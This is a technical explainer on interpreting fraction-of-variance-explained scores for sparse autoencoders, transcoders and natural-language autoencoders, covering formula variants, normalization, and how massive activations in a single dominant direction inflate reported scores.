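# Converting variance-explained scores into interpretable units for methods that explain model activations

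## What a variance-explained score measures and which methods report it

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely an interpretability method can rebuild a language model's internal state after compressing it into a form people can inspect. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the result is no better than guessing the average every time. Statisticians call the same ratio R², the coefficient of determination. Researchers report FVE for sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural-language autoencoders, though many papers instead give the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus FVE.

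### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models including GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers.

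A layer works in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the incoming vector rather than replacing it, so a running total, called the residual stream, passes through the model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the vector at a given layer as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token so far, which makes it a natural thing to study. But the individual numbers in the vector seldom correspond to anything a person would recognize.

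### Three ways to compress an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A direction here is a fixed vector of the same length as the activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper behind Google's collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, write the two halves as

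f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where x is the activation. The encoder (the first formula) computes one weight for each direction, and the function σ sets nearly all of the weights to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. So the code in the middle is a short list of which directions are active and how strongly. The average length of that list is the SAE's L0. For a sense of scale, the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for Alibaba's Qwen models, have dictionaries of roughly 33,000 to 131,000 directions, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token.

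A transcoder has the same sparse code in the middle, but it takes the residual stream just before a layer's MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can then substitute it for the MLP when they trace a computation through the model. The "original" in its score is therefore the MLP's output, not the transcoder's input. Some transcoders also include a skip connection, a linear map from input to output that bypasses the sparse code. McDougall and colleagues find that this lowers the unexplained variance at a given L0. Part of the variance these transcoders explain comes from the linear map rather than from the directions people inspect.

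A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) encodes activations as ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, generates a description of an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, produces an activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an SAE's directions get their labels later, by inspection, whereas in an NLA the English description takes the place of the code. An SAE's FVE would therefore be the same if every label were wrong, because it depends on the directions and weights, whereas an NLA's FVE depends on the words a person reads.

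### How an NLA learns

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the method tests a description by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can check the description directly.

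The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer in question and ends with a learned linear map plus a constant. At first, the verbalizer generates nonsense because it was never trained to take mid-layer activations as input, so training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets, focusing on the information needed to predict the next token. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically get an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 from this stage alone.

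The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to reconstructions with lower squared error get higher rewards and become more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning, by ordinary regression, to turn the sampled descriptions back into activations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point. Nothing else in the objective requires the text to be readable, and in early experiments without a warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE rose.

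FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. The finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. One run, on Google's Gemma-3-27B, went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Later work reports similar scores. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports about 0.8 for an NLA variant on Qwen3-8B that takes in activations from 12 consecutive tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compares the four openly released NLAs, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and finds higher scores on the larger models.

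### The formula on four points

Write x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average of all the activations. Then

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The double bars with the square denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. The top of the fraction is the mean squared reconstruction error. The bottom is the total variance of the activations, which is also the mean squared error of a method that always returns the average activation. Research groups differ on details, such as whether to rescale all activations to the same length first, and these choices affect the result.

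Suppose there are four activations of two numbers each: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from it, so the total variance is 10. Suppose also that method A keeps the first number of each activation and replaces the second with its average, 0, while method B does the reverse.

| Activation | A's reconstruction | A's squared error | B's reconstruction | B's squared error |
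| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 9 |
| (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 1 | (0, −1) | 9 |
| (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 9 |
| (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | 1 | (0, −1) | 9 |

Method A has an FVE of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and Method B has an FVE of 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. Yet each preserves the answer to one yes-or-no question about a point (left or right for A, up or down for B) and loses the answer to the other. The scores differ only because the points lie further apart horizontally than vertically.

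FVE can be negative. A method that negated every point, such as by returning (−3, −1) for (3, 1), would have a squared error of 40 and an FVE of −3.

### Principal components and the variance spectrum

The horizontal and vertical directions in this example are its principal components. The first principal component of any cloud of points is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as there are numbers in each vector. For a cloud shaped like a surfboard, the first component runs from nose to tail, the second from edge to edge, and the third through the thickness of the board.

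Activations have hundreds or thousands of components, too many to picture as a shape, but a bar chart can show them, with one bar per component and each bar's height equal to the variance of the activations along that component. The bars, ordered from tallest on the left to shortest on the right, form the variance spectrum. Their heights add up to the total variance, which is the denominator of the FVE fraction. The four-point example has a spectrum of two bars, with heights 9 and 1.

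Squared errors along perpendicular directions also add up, and this gives a second way to write the score. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the heights of the bars and FVE₁, FVE₂, … are the scores along each component taken separately, then

FVE = w₁·FVE₁ + w₂·FVE₂ + …, where wᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The overall score is the average of the components' scores, weighted by each component's share of the variance. For method A, this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

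Real spectra can be much more lopsided than 9 to 1. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan measured, the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, with the rest spread thinly across the many other components.

### Why 70% explained is not 70% of the content

Reported scores for SAEs vary widely. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active directions per token and obtained scores of 99.6% on GPT-2 and 99.96% on Qwen-2.5-7B. For the older Gemma Scope SAEs, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports unexplained fractions of 0.06 at the first layer and 0.53 at layer 22 on its task prompts, equivalent to FVEs of 0.94 and 0.47.

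Variance explained is a weighted average over components, so a score of 0.7 fits both a method that does equally well on every component and one that reproduces a single component holding 70% of the variance and loses all the others. An NLA's 0.7 therefore doesn't show that the text captures 70% of what is in the activation, and the higher SAE scores don't show that the best SAEs capture practically all of it. The SAEs that score 99.96% on Qwen-2.5-7B are uneven in a milder way: they reproduce the first component, which holds about 99.9% of the variance, almost exactly, but leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The NLA and SAE scores also aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and layers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length, while the SAE figures from Delisle and Tan don't involve such rescaling.

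Variance measures how far activations spread along a direction, which may differ from how much the model relies on that direction. Leaving out a direction that holds a thousandth of the variance lowers the score by 0.001, even if the model's next-word prediction depends on it. McDougall and colleagues note this limitation in their own use of FVU, which measures how well the activations are reconstructed but not how the errors affect the model's predictions. In *ReSAE* (2026), a modified SAE explains less variance than a standard one but better preserves the model's predictions when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once.

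The formula also leaves out the length of the code. It contains only x and x̂, so a method that copied every number in the activation would score a perfect 1 without compressing anything. An SAE with 64 active directions and an NLA description of about 500 tokens might have the same FVE, which would not show how much information each transmitted. A rising FVE is also not evidence that an NLA's text is becoming more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat through training.

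Converting the score into other units can recover some of the missing information, but showing that the text is true requires separate evidence. The equivalent rank is the number of principal components, taken in order from the largest variance, that would match the method's FVE. A conversion into bits uses the rate-distortion function to find the fewest bits per activation that any code would need to reach the same mean squared error. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, compared with deleting the activation.

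## Computing the score so that it can be compared

All of these conversions take an FVE as input, but the same reconstructions can have different FVEs depending on how a researcher averages over tokens, what they subtract, which tokens they include, and whether they rescale the activations first.

### Dividing once or dividing for every token

The formula on the four points adds up the squared errors of all the tokens, adds up their squared distances from the mean, and divides once. This is the pooled score. It is also possible to divide for each token separately and then average the ratios:

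averaged FVE = 1 − mean of ( ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖² )

Suppose there are two tokens. The first lies at a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and its reconstruction has a squared error of 1. The second lies at a squared distance of 1 and has a squared error of 0.5. The pooled score is 1 − 1.5/101, or 98.5%. The per-token ratios are 0.01 and 0.5, which average 0.255, so the averaged score is 74.5%.

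The pooled score is really a weighted average of the same ratios, with each token's weight proportional to its squared distance from the mean. In this example the first token has 99% of the weight. If d is a token's squared distance from the mean and r is its ratio, the gap between the two versions is

pooled FVU − averaged FVU = cov(d, r) / mean(d)

where cov is the covariance, which is negative when tokens far from the mean tend to have low ratios. The two versions agree only if the method does about as well, in relative terms, on tokens near the mean as on tokens far from it.

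Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research warned about the two definitions in *StefanHex's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on LessWrong, after comparing his own pooled scores with scores from SAEBench and getting nonsense. SAEBench is a set of tests for SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied it to more than 200 of them, and Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls it the de facto standard. SAEBench's code used the averaged version, as did SAELens, a software library for SAEs. The mistake is easy to miss in the code because there is a sum before the division. But as Heimersheim explained to a commenter, that sum runs over the entries of each vector, and the code averages over tokens only after the division.

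Another commenter thought the averaged version had to be a bug, since it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. Near-zero denominators are a serious problem. Adding a third token to the example, with a squared distance of 0.01 from the mean and a squared error of 0.5, lowers the pooled score only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but it lowers the averaged score to about −1,580%. Heimersheim had the impression that people regard the two as alternative definitions, though he considers the pooled one more sensible and couldn't find a natural quantity that the averaged one measures.

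He corrected his own results, which compared SAEs with simple clustering, and contacted the SAEBench developers about replacing the formula or offering both. He expected to do the same for SAELens. An explained-variance figure from either tool is therefore ambiguous unless the code version is given. The problem matters less for the SAEBench paper, because Karvonen and colleagues measure fidelity there by mean squared error or loss recovered.

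Changing the definition should not change the ranking of SAEs at one layer, but it may change comparisons between layers. When Heimersheim plotted a group of SAEs under both definitions, the two unexplained fractions were roughly proportional, but the ratio differed between layer 3 and layer 4 of the same model. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that larger SAEs mostly have trouble reconstructing the same contexts as smaller ones, which may be why the two fractions are roughly proportional. An NLA could easily have trouble with different contexts, so it would be risky to assume the same proportionality there.

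A third version computes a score for each entry of the vector and averages the scores. Heimersheim credits the researcher Josh Engels with pointing it out. On the four points, method A scores 1 on the first entry and 0 on the second, and method B scores 0 and 1, so both get 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Rotating the coordinate axes also changes this score, but not the pooled score, because squared distances stay the same.

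### Subtracting the mean

Some calculations divide by the average squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean. That makes zero the score for always returning the zero vector, which is a much easier baseline to beat. The two denominators differ by the squared length of the mean:

mean of ‖x‖² = mean of ‖x − x̄‖² + ‖x̄‖²

If the second term makes up 80% of the total, a method that always returns the average activation scores 0.8 without the subtraction and 0 with it.

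Heimersheim did not subtract the mean at first. When Engels tried to reproduce the clustering result, he got 72% with Heimersheim's formula and 60% with his own, which subtracted the mean. Some of that gap may come from pooling, because the SAEBench code that Engels cited as correct averages per-token ratios. Heimersheim then posted logs with each score before and after the correction, and put the differences at 3 to 8%. One score at layer 4 fell from 0.8044 to 0.7197, which increased the unexplained fraction by a factor of 1.43, though he described the effect as minor. The factor is the same, apart from rounding, for all of his layer-4 results, as expected if only the denominator changed. It implies that the mean accounted for about 30% of the average squared length at that layer. At layer 3 the factor is 1.29, which implies about 22%.

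A training loss can look like an FVU without subtracting the mean. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single SAE dictionary for four language models. Its training loss divides each token's squared error by that token's squared length, with no mean subtracted, and averages the ratios. Its evaluation uses the pooled score with the mean subtracted, so one minus the training loss would not equal the FVE.

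The score also depends on which activations are used to compute the mean. The mean of the activations under evaluation is the constant vector with the lowest squared error, so a mean from any other text makes the denominator larger and the score higher.

Whether to subtract the mean from the errors too is a separate choice. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) do so in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of SAEs whose directions can stay active over many tokens. They compute FVE from the variance of the errors rather than their mean square, so a constant offset in the reconstructions doesn't affect the score. Suppose method A added 2 to the second number of every reconstruction, so that it returned (3, 2) instead of (3, 0). Its mean squared error would rise from 1 to 5 and its ordinary FVE would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The variance of its errors would still be 1, so the FVE computed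 from that variance would still be 0.9.

A bug report for Apache Spark, a data-processing system, describes the same discrepancy in its regression code and notes that the two calculations agree only if the predictor's errors average to zero. An SAE's decoder includes a learned constant, so its average error should be small on text like its training text. It may not be small on other text, and any reconstruction passed to a model includes this error.

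### Choosing the tokens

An FVE depends on which tokens it is computed over. Whether to include the first position of each text usually matters most, because many models have far larger activations there than anywhere else.

The score then also depends on the length of the texts. Heimersheim and SAEBench both used passages of 128 tokens, so the first position made up about 0.8% of the tokens. If the squared distance from the mean were 1,000 times as large for a first-position activation as for an ordinary one, the first position would contribute 89% of the denominator in 128-token passages and 49% in 1,024-token passages. The SAE's score would therefore differ between the two lengths even if length had no effect on how well it reconstructed each activation.

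Researchers handle outlier activations at the first position in different ways. Luo and colleagues remove that position from the activations they train on. Ognev and colleagues use layers about 85% of the way through each model, where they find no such outliers to distort the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention training their NLAs on activations from contexts of more than 500 tokens, which would also exclude the first position. Any of these approaches is reasonable, but the training and scoring choices should match. An SAE trained without first positions may reconstruct them very badly, so a few of them could determine its whole score.

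The type of text can also differ. In the reinforcement-learning stage, half of the activations for the openly released NLAs came from chat data, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not give chat data extra weight for the NLAs on Claude models. SharedSAE selects tokens in a less obvious way. Its four models split text into tokens differently, so Ognev and colleagues cut each text into the shortest stretches that all four can represent exactly and use only the last token of each stretch, which leaves the earlier tokens out of the FVE. The evaluation text is at least separate from the training text, which matters because an SAE can do better on activations it was trained on.

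### Scaling activations to unit length

Dividing every activation by the same constant doesn't change FVE, because the constant cancels. But dividing each activation by its own length, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do for NLAs, does change the score. The activations then all have length 1 and differ only in direction.

On this sphere, FVE has a simple relation to cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Let u be an activation after scaling and û its reconstruction, also of length 1. The squared error is

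‖u − û‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖û‖² − 2 u·û = 2 − 2 cos(u, û)

If c is the mean cosine similarity, the mean squared error is 2(1 − c). The denominator simplifies in the same way. The average squared length is 1, and subtracting the squared length of the mean activation, m², leaves a variance of 1 − m². Therefore

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c) / (1 − m²)

The quantity m measures how closely the activations cluster around a common direction. It is 0 if they cancel out and close to 1 if they all point nearly the same way.

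| m² | FVE when c = 0.9 | c needed for an FVE of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.925 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.97 |

When m² is 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 is almost no better than returning the average direction for every token, which gives a mean cosine of m, or about 0.89. When m² is 0.5, the average direction gets only 0.71, so a method that reaches 0.9 has learned something about individual tokens. Luo and colleagues report cosine similarity beside FVE for activations of ordinary length, which helps separate errors of direction from errors of length. But a large shared component raises the cosine for any method, just as it raises an FVE computed without subtracting the mean.

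The relation changes slightly if the reconstruction's length is not fixed at 1. For a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9, the best length is 0.9, which lowers the squared error from 0.2 to 0.19. If this held for every token, the FVE would be 0.62 instead of 0.6 at m² = 0.5, and 0.05 instead of 0 at m² = 0.8. Minimizing squared error therefore favors shorter reconstructions when their direction is uncertain.

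Scaling activations to unit length also limits how much any one token can contribute to the total. A token's squared distance from the mean can't exceed (1 + m)², where m is the length of the mean, and this is always below 4. An activation that was a thousand times longer than the others therefore no longer dominates, so the pooled and averaged scores will often be closer together. However, dividing by length doesn't remove a direction that nearly all tokens share.

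A score computed on scaled activations does not cover the activation's length, which must be supplied separately if the reconstruction is to go back into the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an edited description to steer a model, they set the size of the change from the length of the original activation. SPARC, an earlier method that shares a dictionary between models, has codes that discard length. Ognev and colleagues report that when the true length of every activation is supplied, SPARC's mean FVE over four models is 0.732 if the active directions are chosen jointly for all the models and 0.613 if they are chosen separately for each. With one typical length per model instead, the same directions score 0.643 and 0.490. An NLA's 0.7 on scaled activations also measures only direction, and it could be lower on the original activations.

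### The vector that the method predicts

A transcoder predicts the MLP's output, so the denominator of its variance-explained score may be much smaller than that for an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer.

Suppose that the residual stream before the MLP has a variance of 100, the MLP's output has a variance of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. A transcoder with a mean squared error of 3 has an FVE of 0.7. If we add its prediction to the incoming residual stream, as the model does with the real MLP output, the error is still 3. But the true sum has a variance of 110, so the FVE is now 0.97. The score rises because most of the sum's variance comes from the unmodified input, not because the transcoder has improved. An SAE with an FVE of 0.97 on that sum would introduce the same amount of squared error as the transcoder with an FVE of 0.7.

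Both scores are correct, but the score of 0.7 is the relevant one for judging whether the transcoder has captured what the MLP does. The absolute error of 3 is more useful than either score for judging how much error enters the model when the transcoder replaces the MLP. The same caution applies to SAEs, which researchers train on attention and MLP outputs as well as on the residual stream.

Methods with several targets need a score for each. Ognev and colleagues compute FVE separately for each of the four SharedSAE models and average the results. The typical lengths of these models' activations differ by as much as a factor of 1,000, and variance grows with the square of length, so a single FVE for the four vectors joined together would have depended almost entirely on the model with the longest activations. The average FVE is 0.803 for SharedSAE when each model chooses its own active directions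 and 0.831 for separate SAEs. Their headline figure of 96.6% is the ratio of these two scores, not an FVE. The shared dictionary leaves an average of 0.197 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.169 for separate SAEs, which is about 17% more error.

### What to report with the score

A score is ready to convert only when a reader can tell which activations it describes. Researchers should therefore report the model, the layer, the exact vector within the layer, the source of the text, the length of the passages and any positions they left out. The formula should show whether the score is pooled, which mean they subtracted, and whether they also removed the average error. If they scaled each activation to unit length, they should also report m² and how they treated the reconstruction's length.

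Publishing the mean squared error, the total variance and the squared length of the mean as separate numbers helps even more, because readers can then compute the pooled score with or without subtracting the mean. They can't compute the averaged score from these numbers, because it depends on how the errors are distributed across individual tokens.

The variance spectrum has to come from the same activations as the score, with the same scaling and the same tokens left out. Otherwise the conversion could, for example, compare an NLA's error on unit-length activations with the principal components of the original activations, and the resulting number of components would not describe either set of activations.

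## When one direction holds most of the variance

In many language models, a few tokens have activations so large that the first principal component does little more than separate them from all the other tokens. FVE then mostly measures how well a method reconstructs those few tokens.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these outliers across many models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call them massive activations, where "activation" means a single entry of the vector. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 entries at a middle layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest entry is about 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. The massive entries are always in the same two places in the vector, and they belong to the first token and the first period or newline. In GPT-2 only the first token has them, while in Mistral-7B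 some commas and words such as "and" have them too.

One or two early layers write these huge values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through seven models. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP adds the huge values, and the 31st layer's MLP adds similar values with the opposite sign. The layers in between add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the huge values stay in the residual stream for most of the model's depth, including the middle layers where researchers often train SAEs.

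The responsible MLP's output in those entries grows with the square of how closely its input matches one direction. The first token nearly always matches because it has no earlier tokens to draw on, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every text. More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produce massive values when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a different trigger, a single entry of the MLP's input, but also locates the cause in one MLP.

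The outliers help the model switch off attention heads, the units that work in parallel in each attention step. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, so it can't give zero weight to all of them. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. That token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, so the head has little effect. The model rescales every vector before each attention step, which gives a token with massive entries almost the same vector in every text, so heads can target it reliably.

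Attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalization step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained about as common, and the model predicted text slightly better. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate on the attention output also keeps the early layers' outputs small. Two equally capable models could therefore have very different variance spectra.

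### How a few tokens can hold 99% of the variance

Suppose 1% of tokens lie at a distance D from the rest along one direction, and the variance in all other directions adds up to 1. The gap between the two groups adds 0.01 × 0.99 × D² to the variance. If D is 50, the gap adds about 25, and the direction holds 96% of the total. If D is 300, it holds 99.9%.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related bound for activations without the mean subtracted. If the first token's squared length is c times the combined squared length of all the other tokens, one direction must hold at least c/(c + 1) of the total. For c = 20, that is 95%. To test whether the first token's length causes this concentration, they blocked the first layer's MLP from adding its output to that token in LLaMA3-8B. The token's length then stayed within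 a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

The change with depth is just as abrupt. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share rises from 21% to 59% to 93% over three consecutive layers. It later declines and is 6% after the model's final normalization. In untrained copies, it stays around 4 to 5% throughout.

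### Splitting the score in two

Content variance is what remains after the first component is removed. Let w be the first component's share of the total variance, and let FVU_first and FVU_content be the unexplained fractions of the first component's variance and of the content variance. Because the overall FVU, like FVE, is an average over components weighted by variance, it splits into two terms:

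FVU_total = w·FVU_first + (1 − w)·FVU_content

If the method reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, the first term disappears and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan call 1/(1 − w) the dominance factor. Suppose the first component holds 97% of the variance and an SAE has an FVE of 99.5%. The unexplained fraction is 0.005, and 0.005/0.03 is about 0.17, so the SAE leaves about 17% of the content variance unexplained.

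Since FVU_first can't be negative, the approximation is an upper limit. If a tenth of the error in this example were along the first component, the content figure would be 15% instead of 17%. For the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the error is along the first component, and the approximation is accurate to within 0.2%. An NLA might reproduce the first component less precisely, so measuring both parts would be safer.

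The approximation is also very sensitive to w. At an FVE of 99.5%, the content figure is 12.5% if w is 0.96 and 25% if w is 0.98. If the reconstructions are available, it is better to compute the content error directly.

### What the SAEs leave out

Delisle and Tan studied GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. They collected five million activations from the middle layer of each, using Wikipedia text cut to at most 128 tokens. On these they trained TopK SAEs that kept the 64 largest weights for each token and set the rest to zero. Each SAE's dictionary had four times as many directions as the activation had entries. They repeated the training from different random starting points.

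The table gives results for five of the models. "Bypass" is their proposed correction, which removes the first component before training. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. The last column shows how much the loss rises when reconstructions replace the activations.

| Model | Share of first component | FVE | Content unexplained | Content unexplained with bypass | Rise in loss, standard → bypass |
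| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Ranking the models by FVE is misleading. Qwen's SAE has the highest score but leaves the most content unexplained, while Gemma's has the lowest score but does better on content than three of the others.

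An experiment on DINOv2, a vision model that processes an image as a grid of patches, shows the effect within a single model. Delisle and Tan moved the outlying values from the patches into an extra token, which lowered the first component's share of the variance from 96% to 4%. The FVE of SAEs trained on the patches fell from 98.7% to 58.5%, but the unexplained content rose only from 34% to 43%.

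The SAEs still capture a lot of the content, leaving 12 to 32% of the content variance unexplained, depending on the model. Delisle and Tan compared them with two baselines on the same activations. Using the 64 principal components that follow the first left 34 to 74% unexplained, and choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 21 to 64%. The SAEs beat both baselines on every model tested.

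Many published scores are also less distorted than these. For the released Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 SAEs, the content figure is typically only 2 to 5% higher than the total unexplained fraction, but for Gemma Scope 2 it is about twice that fraction.

### Important directions that don't recur

The first component also affects which dictionary directions seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked directions by how much the loss rose when they set each one's weight to zero. They then checked whether each direction had a close match in an SAE trained from another starting point. In GPT-2, only about 3 of the top 50 had a match, compared with about 23 of 50 directions chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a similar result. In Gemma-2-9B, where the first component is less dominant, 92% of the top 50 had a match, a higher share than in the dictionary as a whole.

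This happens because a TopK SAE can rebuild a single component in infinitely many ways. If the component needs a value of a, two directions tilted 80 degrees to opposite sides of it can produce that value exactly, because their sideways parts cancel. Other tilts work just as well, so different training runs learn different directions. Removing one of the pair leaves a squared error of 8.3a², while removing both leaves a². A direction can therefore rank as important because deleting it breaks a cancellation. In four models, deleting only the sideways parts of the top directions reproduced 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss.

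Content FVE wouldn't reveal this problem either. A small penalty on weight size raised recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95%, but the unexplained content stayed at about 14%. Recurrence also depends on the ranking method. When Delisle and Tan replaced each nonzero weight with another typical nonzero value instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any other correction, compared with only 28% in Pythia-1.4B.

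Bypass addresses the cause by subtracting the first component from each activation, training the SAE on the rest, and adding the exact first component back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, the share of the top 50 directions that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving directions partly aligned with the first component out of the ranking works about as well, with 77.5–96% recurring.

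The gains in reconstruction vary more. Bypass reduced Qwen's unexplained content by a third and the rise in loss by 44%, but most other models improved by only a few percent on content and by up to about 11% on loss. The improvement probably comes from freeing up some of the SAE's limited number of active directions. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active directions in standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen are partly aligned with the first component. Bypass transmits one extra number per token, but reducing the SAE to 63 active directions to compensate still preserved 68 to 80% of the content gain on three models and 99% on Qwen.

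Qwen's overall FVE barely registers the change, rising from 99.963% to 99.976%.

### Comparing the corrections

Some corrections change only the score, while others change the activations the SAE learns from. Delisle and Tan compared several of the latter on Qwen-2.5-7B and undid each transformation before measuring the error. In this comparison, Bypass uses 63 active directions plus the first component.

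| Training method | FVE | Content unexplained | Loss with reconstructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.960% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Bypass | 99.975% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Normalizing each activation | 99.941% | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Leaving out extreme activations | 68.5% | 25,329% | 2.866 |
| Whitening | 99.904% | 19.6% | 2.465 |

**Reporting content FVE** requires no retraining, and content FVE is less sensitive to text length than FVE is. Delisle and Tan scored a released Pythia-160M SAE on 128-token passages and on 2,049-token passages made by joining texts. FVE was 97.6% on the short passages and 88.1% on the long ones, where outliers are rarer, while content FVE was 80.6% on the short passages and 82.2% on the long ones. Removing one component may not always be enough, but in Pythia-160M it raised the recurrence of the top directions from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 gave little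 or no further gain.

**Dropping the first position** greatly reduces the first component's share of variance in only some models. The share falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even in Llama, the share is still 91% after dropping the first position if the text lacks the special token that normally marks its start.

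A more general version is to leave out any activation with an extreme length. For the Qwen-Scope SAEs, removing about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers brought the content and total figures to within 3% of each other. Those SAEs had no extreme activations in their training data, so they reconstruct such activations very badly. At layer 7, their FVE is below zero over all tokens and 76 to 79% after filtering. The filtered score fairly describes ordinary tokens, but anyone who puts the reconstructions into the model should keep the original activations for tokens with extreme activations.

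Normalizing each activation can bring the total and content figures close together. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, scales each activation to unit length before training and scoring. For one of those SAEs, the content figure is 10.9 times the total figure in the original units but only 1.03 times the total figure in the normalized units. The SAE researchers on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread instead multiply all activations by one constant, which does not bring the two figures closer together.

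A more useful score doesn't guarantee a better SAE. On Qwen, training the SAE on normalized activations increased both the unexplained content and the loss. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also rescale activations for NLAs, because activation lengths vary so much between models and positions. The first component's share of the variance therefore has to be measured after rescaling.

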